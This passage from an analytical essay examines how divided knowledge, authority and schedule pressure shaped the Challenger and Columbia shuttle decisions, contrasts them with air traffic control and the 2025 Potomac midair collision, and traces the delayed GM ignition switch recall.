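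These figures are less certain than the link between cold and damage. The coldest earlier flight was at 53°F, 22 degrees warmer than 31°F, so the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data. No field joint had failed completely before Challenger, so the statisticians also had to assume how often damage would lead to disaster.

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers' presentation. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he argued that Thiokol's engineers had reached the right conclusion but had scattered the evidence across charts that never set damage against temperature for every flight. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports Tufte's view that a complete display would probably have changed the decision, but adds that it is unclear how much of the data anyone had collected in one place. It also notes that Thiokol faxed NASA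 the same data it had previously used to support launches. Boisjoly testified that he had copied his main chart word for word from the Washington briefing of the previous August, which had concluded that it was safe to fly.

In *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), Wade Robison, Boisjoly, David Hoeker and Stefan Young replied to Tufte, arguing that the engineers did not have all the temperatures he plotted. They added that he had mixed O-ring temperatures with those of the surrounding air, which can differ by many degrees. They also said he had measured the wrong effect. His chart combined several kinds of damage in one score, while the engineers were worried specifically about blow-by.

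Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the point about the wrong effect is strong. Thiokol's managers already expected some damage and believed the joint could survive it. A chart showing that cold made damage almost certain would have answered the objection about the 75°F flight, but it would not have shown that a damaged joint would fail.

Vaughan believes the complete chart would have stopped the launch, because it would have met NASA's demand for numbers. She says the engineers had the data, and points out that two Commission investigators who were not engineers made the comparison after the accident. In her view, nobody thought to make it that night because people under pressure fall back on their usual routines.

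Vaughan's disagreement with Robison and his co-authors affects how far the missing chart counts as a case of structural secrecy. If the engineers lacked the temperatures of the undamaged flights, the knowledge was divided between Thiokol and NASA. If they had them, a single group failed to analyze its own data. In either case, the evening of the teleconference was a poor time to start compiling the temperatures. Thiokol had named cold as a factor almost a year earlier, which left ample time to request any that were missing.

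### Mistake or misuse of power?

The Presidential Commission concluded that the decision to launch was flawed, and that the officials who made it would very probably have decided differently if they had known all the facts. It criticized Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of passing them upwards. It also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Better communication would not necessarily have changed that motive. *Power to Explore*, the official history of the Marshall centre, observes that the Commission's emphasis on poor communication has dominated later accounts of the accident.

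Boisjoly and McDonald supplied much of the evidence against the managers. The Online Ethics Center credits McDonald with alerting the Commission to the teleconference. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the Utah room spoke in favour of launching, and that nobody polled the engineers before the managers decided. He also felt that NASA had reversed the burden of proof by making Thiokol show that the launch was unsafe, when it normally had to show that a launch was safe. Lund agreed, and said he recognized the change only several days later.

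No engineer could have met that standard. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's six field joints held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers could show only that NASA was leaving the range of conditions it had tested.

Vaughan accepts most of these facts but explains them differently. In her account, everyone that night did what they normally did at launch reviews. Marshall's managers attacked a weak analysis, as reviewers were supposed to, though more harshly than usual. Some of the charts also contradicted the proposed 53°F limit. People with doubts kept quiet because they were junior or had not worked on the boosters recently. Vaughan reports that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the rings but no catastrophe, and that the one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing on the line. If she is right,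 the warning was less clear that night than it seems in hindsight.

Vaughan also found that the managers followed NASA's rules on the night of the teleconference. In an interview with Davies (1996), *Risk in the rules*, she said that the Commission had got this point wrong and that the press had made the mistake its main story. Good evidence supports her view. NASA had no minimum temperature for the booster joints, so launching in the cold required no waiver. Thiokol gave its approval in writing, signed by the manager who normally signed such documents. Mulloy and Reinartz considered the matter closed, and project managers settled many problems without telling Aldrich.

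Programme rules required managers to report critical problems to Aldrich and, through him, to Moore. Aldrich concluded that Marshall's managers had not thought this problem serious enough to qualify. They could therefore follow the rule as they understood it without reporting the dispute that might have shown their judgement to be wrong. That afternoon, NASA had also asked its mission management team, which included Mulloy, to call if any problem arose. Vaughan's evidence makes it unlikely that the managers deliberately broke the rules, but it does not show that they used their discretion well.

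It also does not answer Boisjoly, whose complaint did not depend on a broken rule. He told the Commission that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. He objected that they had been under pressure and had decided wrongly.

In an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow objected more broadly that Vaughan had substituted culture for power in her explanation. In his view, the engineers who opposed the launch had not come to accept this risk as normal; they protested, and their superiors overruled them.

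Vaughan had already written about power in 1998, but mostly about power exercised far from the teleconference. She argued that senior NASA officials, Congress and the White House had "set up the tragedy" through earlier political bargains, which made frequent, cheap flights a priority and moved much of the work to contractors. That explains why Marshall and Thiokol were under pressure, but not why four managers could set aside the advice of their own specialists in half an hour. Perrow's criticism is most convincing about that half hour and less so about the years of earlier flights, when engineers and managers had mostly agreed that the damage was acceptable.

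### Information, authority and schedule

Divided knowledge cannot explain why Thiokol reversed its recommendation. The managers and engineers were in the same room, and the managers twice heard the case against launching from the people who knew the joint best. They disagreed about what the evidence meant, and the managers prevailed because they outranked the engineers. Lund changed his position after an important customer attacked his recommendation and his superior told him to think like a manager.

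The effect of the customer's displeasure on the others is harder to judge. Mason testified that the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him. Aerossurance reports suggestions that Thiokol's managers feared for a new booster contract and that the White House wanted Challenger in orbit for the president's State of the Union address, but adds that nobody ever proved any White House pressure.

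The schedule affected the evening less directly. Mulloy became notorious for asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. He conceded that he might have used some of those words, meaning that a 53°F limit could ground the shuttle until spring. But he said he had met nobody outside Kennedy who had heard them, and if nobody there did, they cannot have influenced the managers in Utah. The fuelling deadline probably did more harm. To meet it, Thiokol's engineers sent charts they had not checked together, and Marshall's managers used the inconsistencies against them.

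Divided knowledge helps to explain why NASA accepted the reversal. Hardy and Lucas later indicated that they would have opposed the launch if they had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers objected. Hardy's statement does not rest only on hindsight, because he had said during the call that he would not go against Thiokol's advice. Reinartz's general question to 34 people on a telephone line was a poor way to find out what the engineers thought. If he had asked Boisjoly and Thompson by name, he would probably have learned that Thiokol was still divided.

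It is less certain whether the officials above Marshall would have stopped the launch, because another contractor's doubts did reach them. The cold had covered parts of the launch tower in ice. At a 9 a.m. meeting, Rockwell International, which built the orbiter, warned Aldrich that it could not predict where the ice would fly when the engines started. A Rockwell vice president testified that he had told the meeting that the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Rockwell's executives believed they had made their opposition clear, but Aldrich remembered that the company had withheld unqualified approval without asking him to stop. NASA's own engineers thought the risk was small, and he went ahead with the launch.

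The Commission agreed that Rockwell's advice had been ambiguous and concluded that the ice did not cause the accident. But it found the decision to launch questionable, and noted that NASA again seemed to want a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. Aldrich might have reacted more strongly to Thiokol's original recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Thomas, the launch director, testified that NASA would not have launched if he and his colleagues had known of that limit.

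## Columbia, and air traffic control as a contrasting case

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the loss to a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the front edge of the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure. Engineers had seen the strike on film the day after launch and asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but NASA's managers did not obtain them.

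### What NASA changed after Challenger

NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster joint and return to flight. It also moved management of the shuttle programme from Houston to headquarters in Washington, hoping to avoid repeating the communication failures that had preceded the accident, and set up a new safety office there. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew, so the technical repair worked.

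The organizational repairs were weaker. The Presidential Commission had asked for a safety office with "direct authority" throughout the agency. According to *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report on NASA as an organization, the new office never received that authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director, and the shuttle's safety staff depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding. NASA had added an office at the top without removing the dependence on others for information that had weakened its safety staff before Challenger.

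Other changes worked against the reforms. The shuttle budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA cut the workforce and handed many duties, including some safety oversight, to contractors. One of them, United Space Alliance, became responsible for most shuttle operations, so more of the relevant knowledge was outside the agency. By 2003 the programme's manager again worked in Houston. Headquarters was pressing to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and the timetable left no time for unexpected problems.

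### The foam strike and the model

Foam had hit shuttles throughout the programme, although the design rules allowed no debris. Two flights before Columbia's, a piece from the same part of the tank had dented a cover on a booster. The next Flight Readiness Review classed foam loss as an accepted risk, much as earlier reviews had accepted O-ring damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team during Columbia's flight, had attended that review. On 21 January, with Columbia in orbit, she wrote that the rationale "was lousy then and still is". The board points out that calling foam a danger to the shuttle would now have contradicted a conclusion that many of those involved had helped to reach one mission earlier.

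Nobody on the ground knew exactly where the foam had struck. Three tracking cameras were in a position to film it, but one lost the shuttle, one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and one showed only the top of the wing. The location mattered because different materials protected different parts of the wing. Ceramic tiles covered the underside, while panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard heat-resistant composite, formed the leading edge.

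Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance formed a Debris Assessment Team. Boeing's analysts worked through a holiday weekend and estimated that an object up to 20 inches (50 centimetres) long had hit the wing at about 500 miles (800 kilometres) an hour. They predicted the damage to the tiles with Crater, an equation that uses a projectile's size, density and speed and the tile's strength to calculate how deep the projectile will go. Boeing had tested Crater with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times that size, at roughly 1,200 cubic inches. The equation was valid for diameters between 0.4 and 2 inches, but the analysts had to enter 6 inches.

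Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this result, partly because the equation had overestimated the damage in tests with small objects and partly because it did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. The tougher layer was a valid reason for some doubt. But the team had no test to support its assumption that the equation would also overestimate the damage from an object 400 times larger.

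The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. He did not consult Boeing's more experienced analysts in Huntington Beach, California. The company had finished moving the job from there to Houston that same month. The reorganization separated a doubtful result from the people best able to judge it, which makes this a small, clear case of structural secrecy.

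The team assessed the leading edge with a similar formula, based on tests with ice. The formula predicted that a strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam hit at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. Some of them were uneasy about this judgment, but the team did no other analysis of the panels and concentrated on the tiles.

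### Three requests for photographs

Photographs from military telescopes or satellites might have settled the question. Three requests for them moved through NASA separately.

| Who asked | Who received the request | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, head of the group that studied the launch film, on 17 January | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy | On 22 January Hale telephoned a military representative who did not normally handle such requests |
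| Bob White of United Space Alliance, on behalf of employees on the debris team, on 21 January | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration in Houston | Austin asked a Defense Department office what getting pictures would involve, and the office began work on it |
| Rodney Rocha, NASA's co-chair of the debris team, on 21 January | Paul Shack, a manager in Houston's engineering directorate | Shack replied the next day that the managers responsible for the orbiter were not asking for outside pictures |

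Neither Hale nor Austin had consulted Ham. When Austin told her on 22 January what they had done, she tried to find out who had a "requirement" for pictures. She asked four officials, none of whom had one, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. At 8:30 a.m. NASA withdrew its request to the military, within 90 minutes of making it.

The debris team heard only that managers had said no. Its members did not realize that managers were responding partly to Hale's telephone call, so they took the refusal as a final answer to their own request. Ham has said publicly that she did not know the team wanted pictures. If so, each side misread the other, partly because of the organization's structure. Under NASA's procedures, the team should have become a "Tiger Team" reporting to shuttle managers, but nobody gave it that status. Rocha therefore sent the request through his own engineering department,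 which made it look to managers like an engineer's wish rather than an operational need.

Structure explains only part of this case. By the board's reconstruction, Austin told Ham about his conversation with White, so she could have followed up with one call. She also gave reasons for not wanting the pictures, no matter who had asked for them: turning the shuttle would interrupt experiments, earlier pictures had been poor, and nothing could be done about any damage. No one in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures were, and the board found no sign that anyone tried to find out.

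A United Space Alliance manager told Pam Madera, the team's other co-chair, that NASA would seek pictures only if the need was "mandatory". When investigators later asked what that meant, most of the team shrugged. The engineers needed pictures to show that the damage might be serious, but to get them they first had to show that it was serious. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar reversal of the burden of proof in 1986.

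Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later said he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the request for him, but he declined because he thought managers would refuse again. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, also heard that some staff might want military pictures, and left the decision to the shuttle's managers.

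### The briefing that reached the managers

At 7 a.m. on 24 January the Debris Assessment Team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the mission. So many engineers came that they stood along the hallway. The team described five damage scenarios and stressed how uncertain these were, since nobody knew where the foam had hit and the model was being used far outside its tested range. The team concluded that the analysis did not show a danger to the shuttle. It had considered including a slide asking again for pictures, but left it out.

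An hour later McCormack summarized the briefing aloud to the Mission Management Team, as the third item of the meeting and without the engineers' charts. Nobody asked a technical question or requested the written analysis, and the uncertainty about the leading edge never fully reached the managers. Some of it had been lost before McCormack spoke, because the engineers themselves had turned "we cannot tell" into a finding that no danger had been shown. NASA's managers in 2003 accepted without question a weak case for continuing the mission, although in 1986 they had attacked a weak case against launching.

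The managers knew that foam could destroy a shuttle. Two days earlier Ham had asked by e-mail whether they could rule out serious damage from any piece of foam, and Austin had answered "NO", naming the leading-edge panels among the critical areas. But neither the managers nor the engineers knew that this wing had a hole in it, so pooling what people already knew would not have revealed it. Pooling might have shown how little anyone knew, which would have been a reason to take a photograph.

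The board's agreement with Vaughan is not independent support for her theory. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, describes how she testified to the board and joined it as a consultant and staff researcher. She was the main author of the report's chapter 8, which compares the two accidents and applies her idea of the normalization of deviance to the foam. The e-mails, logs and transcripts are better evidence, because NASA's staff produced them before anyone knew how the flight would end.

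### Why air traffic control mostly stayed safe

Vaughan wanted to know whether an organization under similar pressure could avoid such failures. She chose to study American air traffic control, run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Like NASA, it is a government monopoly that works to deadlines, relies on skilled technical staff and has long been short of money. She sat with controllers as they worked at four sites around Boston, mainly in 2000 and 2001, and returned after the attacks of September 11 and again in 2017.

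Vaughan gives three main reasons for the system's record. The first is that controllers negotiate all day. Each is responsible for a block of sky and must hand every aircraft to the controller of the next block, who can refuse it by answering "unable". The sender must then hold the aircraft, which crowds the sender's own airspace and soon backs up traffic behind it. The two people who can settle a disagreement therefore learn of it at once.

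Controllers also share one task and much of the same training. In towers and radar rooms they work in small teams, traditionally close enough to overhear one another. NASA's engineers, by contrast, specialized in different parts of the shuttle, and people outside a specialty had trouble judging its evidence.

Lastly, controllers have a formal say in new technology. The FAA used to impose the same equipment and rules everywhere, and controllers quietly adapted them to local conditions. In the 1990s, after several public failures, the Clinton administration gave controllers a legal right to help design and introduce new systems. Controllers also have a union, which NASA's engineers did not have.

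The merger of radar facilities in Boston tested these arrangements. In January 2004 controllers from Manchester, New Hampshire, moved into a new building with Boston's controllers, and the FAA planned for each group to learn the other's airspace. The room was so large that people could no longer hear one another, and one controller compared the move to going "from a shoe box to an airplane hangar". Supervisors worked inside a ring of desks with only three gaps, so they could not reach their controllers quickly. Manchester's staff received Boston's higher salary before they could handle Boston's harder airspace, which caused resentment, and the first two to train on that airspace failed.

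Managers, union representatives and controllers from both groups formed a committee, which argued a lot at first. The committee split the ring into two smaller ones with four exits each. It divided the airspace into north and south, with some sectors that both groups worked, and tied pay to the level of difficulty each controller had mastered. Later mergers used Boston as a model. Vaughan gives no error rates from before and after these changes, so her account is good evidence that staff found and repaired the problems, but not that flying over Boston became safer.

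### The limits of the comparison

Vaughan acknowledges that the technologies differ. Airliners are standard products, while the shuttle was an experimental vehicle. A controller who misjudges a gap usually finds out within minutes and can correct it. NASA's engineers learned most from inspecting hardware after a flight, and the shuttle had flown only 113 missions by the time Columbia was lost, fewer flights than a busy airport handles in a day. Controllers might therefore have done better than NASA's engineers even under NASA's hierarchy, because they get more practice and faster feedback.

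It is also impossible to tell from two organizations which difference mattered, because the controllers had a union, a common task, a legal voice and a familiar technology all at once. Vaughan started the NASA study after a disaster and looked for its causes. At the air traffic facilities she watched a working system, where a dangerous arrangement could look resilient because it had not yet killed anyone.

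### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, less than a year after Vaughan published the comparison, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, completed its inquiry a year later with *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), gave the Senate the full analysis in *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

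The helicopter was flying along Route 4, which followed the east bank of the river and passed beneath the approach to the airport's runway 33. Even a helicopter that followed the bank at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet (61 metres) would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The FAA told investigators that it had not designed the routes to separate helicopters from airplanes, but three pilots from the Army battalion had assumed that it had. Two of the four pilots interviewed at the jet's airline had never heard of the helicopter routes.

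Divided information also played a part that night. The controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to runway 33, but the word did not come through on their radio. About 17 seconds before the collision, he told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words.

Evidence of the danger had been building for years. AVweb's *NTSB Issues ‘Urgent’ Call to Prohibit DCA Helo Traffic* reports that the NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, when there were 944,179 commercial operations. That works out to the 390 a month in Homendy's testimony, which defines an encounter as a gap of less than one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The total overstates the danger, because in many cases the pilots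 may have been watching each other and keeping safely apart. The 348 encounters within 500 feet that radar data showed on Routes 1 and 4 between January 2018 and February 2025 are harder to dismiss.

Few of those involved had seen these figures. The Army did not take part in the FAA's data-sharing programme or ask for its data, and did not monitor its own helicopters' flights, so it did not know that they often flew above the permitted height. Its brigade safety manager knew of no near-collision reports from its pilots. The airline studied its pilots' reports and cockpit collision warnings, but could not see the FAA's data on how close aircraft had come to each other. Helicopters often set off those warnings in airliners without their crews learning of it. When one helicopter operator found out, it changed its procedures.

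The FAA's air traffic branch, by contrast, had access to nearly all the data. One of its systems automatically flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the staff who reviewed them mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classed none as a near midair collision. Nobody had used the radar data to count close encounters. The FAA also could not produce records of the yearly helicopter route reviews that its own rules required.

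Controllers in the airport's tower had recognized the danger without any of these databases. After a near miss in almost the same place in 2013, their working group proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and raised the matter again in later years. Members recalled that higher management did not explain the lack of action. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

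Vaughan's account fits well with what happened inside the tower, where controllers talked to one another and correctly identified the hazard. But although they had a say in new technology, they had no power over a helicopter route, and their discussions did not oblige anyone above them to respond. Some staff also held information back out of fear. Homendy reports that some in the air traffic branch were afraid of retaliation, and that one safety specialist would speak to investigators only after she had retired.

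The collision also casts doubt on the improvising that Vaughan admired. In her study, controllers responded to each unsuitable change by asking "How can we make this work here?" In Washington, the tower's operations manager similarly testified that controllers coped with too many closely spaced arrivals by "making it work". They sent some jets to runway 33 and relied heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another. This kept traffic moving, but it may also have made the schedule look more manageable to the FAA than it was.

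The statement of probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins with the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review the route and the data or act on recommendations. It lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the FAA, aircraft operators and others only as a contributing factor. That order fits the evidence, because the FAA had both the data and the controllers' warnings. Divided knowledge does explain why the Army and the airline did not see the pattern.

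## The General Motors ignition switch

On 7 February 2014 General Motors (GM), the largest American carmaker, announced a recall of small cars whose ignition switches could turn off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. A GM engineer had known that the switch turned too easily before the first of these cars went on sale in 2002. Most of the people at GM who first handled complaints about the switch did not think it was a safety problem, whereas NASA's engineers had treated the O-rings as a question of flight safety.

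GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His law firm interviewed more than 230 people for the *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014). A year later, GM admitted the facts set out in a detailed statement, which prosecutors attached to the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

### How a loose key disabled the airbags

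A spring-loaded plunger inside the switch kept the key from slipping out of the Run position. GM specified in 2001 that turning the key from Run to Accessory should take at least 15 newton-centimetres, about the twist from a 1.5-kilogram weight hanging one centimetre from the axis. Early switches from the supplier, Delphi, repeatedly fell short. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge of the part, knew this, but fixing it risked electrical trouble, extra cost and delay. He wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told Delphi to carry on. GM put the switch in the Saturn Ion, then in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models.

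While the car was moving, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key to the Accessory position. The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbag control module also lost power, so the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

Some GM employees understood this last effect by 2001. But the engineers who investigated the Cobalt's stalling in 2004 and 2005 did not, according to *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas's 2014 testimony to the Senate.

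### Stalling as a "customer convenience" problem

Customers began complaining almost as soon as the Ion went on sale. In November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries into changing the design for new cars. The engineers regarded the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience". Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes Valukas as writing that they saw the problem as "something annoying but not particularly problematic".

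The engineers could reject a repair because of its cost under this label. They closed the first inquiry because none of the proposals offered "an acceptable business case". One proposal was to replace the slot in the head of the key with a hole, which would have given a heavy key ring less leverage. An improved key head would have cost less than a dollar a car.

The label also narrowed the questions people asked, since engineers discussing an annoyance had little reason to list every system that stopped with the engine or to consult airbag specialists. GM did have a committee, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, which Valukas explains included engineers from different vehicle systems so that they could recognize when a problem in one part affected another. On 1 March 2005 its members received a presentation with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. The day before,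 GM had warned dealers that the fault could cause "Loss of Electrical Systems", and asking which systems were affected would soon have led to the airbags.

The engineers called the stalls an inconvenience partly because they did not know that the switch could also disable the airbags, and they did not find this out partly because they thought the stalls were only an inconvenience. That summer the product investigations group, which handled faults in cars already on the road, took the stalls to the first meeting of GM's recall process. The officials there also saw no safety concern and dropped the matter.

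GM learned of the failed airbags separately, through crash reports and legal claims. In 2007 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, asked GM about the high number of complaints. John Sprague, an engineer who worked with GM's liability lawyers, then began tracking the Cobalt cases, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). One group at GM now knew about loose keys, and another knew about airbags that did not inflate.

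### The trooper's report

In October 2006 a Cobalt hit a telephone box and two trees in Wisconsin. Its airbags did not inflate, and two teenage passengers died. Keith Young, the state trooper who investigated, searched the complaints that drivers had sent to NHTSA and found five about Cobalts stalling on the road. Three of those drivers said their legs had touched the ignition or key chain. Young also found the bulletin GM had sent to dealers about the switch. In February 2007 he concluded that the key had apparently slipped to Accessory and prevented the airbags from inflating.

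Two months later the Indiana University Transportation Research Center's *On-Site Air Bag Non-Deployment Investigation* (2007), sponsored by NHTSA, proposed the same explanation. Young made the connection without GM's confidential data. He started from a single wrecked car, in which the loose key and the failed airbags were parts of one event, whereas GM had assigned the two problems to different people.

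GM had an electronic copy of Young's report in 2007, but none of the engineers investigating the switch reported seeing it until 2014. Edwards, Beech and Plume (2014) report that Young had also sent his finding to NHTSA. The regulator therefore had the explanation from two sources, and its failure to act on them had little to do with dependence on GM. In *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's majority staff blamed NHTSA for missing several opportunities to identify the defect. According to Michigan Public (2014), they also criticized NHTSA's staff for misunderstanding how the vehicles worked and failing to share information.

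GM's lawyers came close to piecing together the fault in early 2011. While they were handling a claim over a fatal crash in Tennessee, a GM engineer told them that the car's computer had recorded the ignition as Off, a position that cut power to the airbag module. This created a risk of punitive damages, and GM settled the case three months later. In July 2011 the lawyers also took the unusual step of arranging a meeting with the product investigations group, where Sprague showed photographs of three serious crashes.

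By then, the people who needed to talk to one another held the following pieces.

| Who | What they had by July 2011 |
|---|---|
| DeGiorgio, the switch engineer | Tests showing that the original switch was too weak, and his own decision in 2006 to strengthen it |
| Engineers and investigators who had handled the stalls | Complaints, test drives and a dealer bulletin about keys that turned too easily |
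| Sprague, the airbag engineer | A list of Cobalt crashes without airbags, many with the ignition recorded as Accessory or Off |
| GM's lawyers | An engineer's explanation that the Off position had disabled the airbags in Tennessee |
| NHTSA | Young's finding, the Indiana University study, and complaints about both stalls and airbags |

### A new switch with the old part number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a switch with a longer plunger, which held the key more firmly. GM normally gave a part a new number whenever its fit, form or function changed, but he kept the old number, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain* points out that a new number would have alerted GM's investigators and federal regulators.

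The unchanged part number misled the airbag investigators. Sprague had noticed that the failures seemed to affect Cobalts from model years 2005 to 2007 but not later ones, so investigators looked for something that had changed between the two groups. GM's records showed the same ignition switch in all the cars, so the switch did not seem to explain why only the older ones failed. Investigators considered other causes, including a brief electrical fault.

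In spring 2012 several engineers visited a salvage yard to look for that electrical fault. One of them noticed how little effort it took to turn the key in a 2006 Cobalt, and the group sent someone to a bait and tackle shop for fishing scales to measure the force. An electrical engineer, who now knew what to look for, then searched GM's own records and found the old complaints and the dealer bulletin. The next day he told his boss that the loose switch was a probable cause of the airbag failures.

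In May the engineers returned with better instruments. They confirmed that most of the cars from model years 2003 to 2007 fell below GM's torque specification and that cars built after some point in 2006 had stronger switches. The investigator in charge had asked DeGiorgio what might explain such a difference, and DeGiorgio had denied making any relevant change. Valukas testified at a House hearing that colleagues had asked DeGiorgio about it four times (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016).

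GM's investigators could have settled the question by taking apart an old switch and a new one. An expert working for the family of a woman killed in Georgia in 2010 did so first. On 29 April 2013 the family's lawyer showed DeGiorgio X-rays in which the plunger from the woman's car was much shorter than the one from a later Cobalt. DeGiorgio still denied knowing of a change, but the next day he opened two switches himself and saw the difference.

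Other engineers had known about the new switch for years. In March 2007, during an inquiry into another problem with the Ion, someone had noted that DeGiorgio had increased the plunger's force. The airbag investigators had no obvious reason to look at that inquiry.

### From diagnosis to recall

The part number confused investigators about the newer cars, but it does not explain why GM left the older ones on the road after May 2012. By then its engineers had measured those switches and knew that a weak one could disable the airbags. The law required GM to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, but GM took about 20 months.

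Employees spent much of that time in meetings about the remedy. They wanted an affordable repair, enough spare parts and a complete explanation of why the later cars were different. Meanwhile GM's dealers kept selling used cars with the old switch, about 800 of them under a GM programme that certified their safety. In June 2013 a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt hit trees and the driver's airbag failed.

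The case finally entered the formal recall process in November 2013. That month GM told NHTSA that it typically took 13 days from this stage to decide on a recall. This time, the vice presidents responsible for the decision took almost three months.

The recall came more than nine years after GM's first engineering inquiry and about eleven years after the first complaints. It initially covered about 700,000 cars, but Bloomberg (2015) puts the eventual total at 2.59 million.

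By September 2015 GM had acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped the airbags from deploying. A compensation fund financed by GM accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. According to the fund's final report, which Autoblog (2015) reproduces, the fund did not carry out engineering analyses to establish whether the switch had caused each death or injury. It also disregarded drivers' own negligence, such as speeding or drunk driving, although the files showed clear evidence of negligence in 61 per cent of the accepted claims. The accepted claims therefore do not establish CNNMoney's (2015) figure of 124 people killed by the switch. The true number could be lower, or it could be higher if some of the 349 death claims the fund rejected were valid.

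In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and had misled consumers. Prosecutors charged the company, but no individuals, with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud. They agreed to defer the case for three years and then seek to dismiss it if GM kept to the agreement.

### Divided knowledge or concealment?

Valukas testified to the House that he had found no evidence that anyone deliberately withheld information they considered relevant to safety. GM took a similar position. Godown (2014), in *GM's Responses to Additional Questions*, told Congress that no single person at the company had been involved in all the events.

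There is good evidence that many of the engineers sincerely misjudged the danger in the early years. In June 2005 GM publicly acknowledged that a driver could turn off a moving Cobalt by bumping the key, and told a newspaper that this was not a safety issue. A company trying to hide a defect it knew to be deadly would be unlikely to say this publicly. The low estimated cost of a recall is also evidence against a careful decision to hide the fault. The GM presentation *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014) estimated that recalling 709,741 cars would cost between $14.2 million and $37.7 million, or about $20 to $53 each.

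But GM could have seen that a stalling car was dangerous without knowing about the airbags. During the first inquiry, the Cobalt's own vehicle performance manager argued that losing power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem, regardless of what a repair would cost. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and acknowledged that the loss of power steering was a safety defect by itself. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* adds that stalling had already led to more than 300 safety recalls. Divided knowledge explains why the engineers missed the connection with the airbags, but it does much less to explain why they decided to treat stalling as an inconvenience.

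As early as 2005, a senior manager in GM's product investigations also deliberately concealed information. GM's first notice to dealers had used the word "stall", but he ordered staff to leave it out of the bulletin that replaced the notice. He knew customers would naturally use the word, and he wanted to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. As a result, a dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. Only about 430 customers ever received the key insert it recommended. The manager may have believed the stalls were harmless, but he still hid information from people who could have reached a different conclusion.

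DeGiorgio's motives are harder to establish. He told Valukas that he should have changed the part number, and Valukas did not think GM staff had worded the 2006 change to hide a safety problem. But Fortune (2014) suggested that DeGiorgio's alleged deception was perhaps the main reason for the delay. His repeated denials, especially after he had seen the photographs, make an innocent explanation hard to accept. Still, his silence misled the company for so long only because the investigators relied on his answers and the part number instead of opening the switches.

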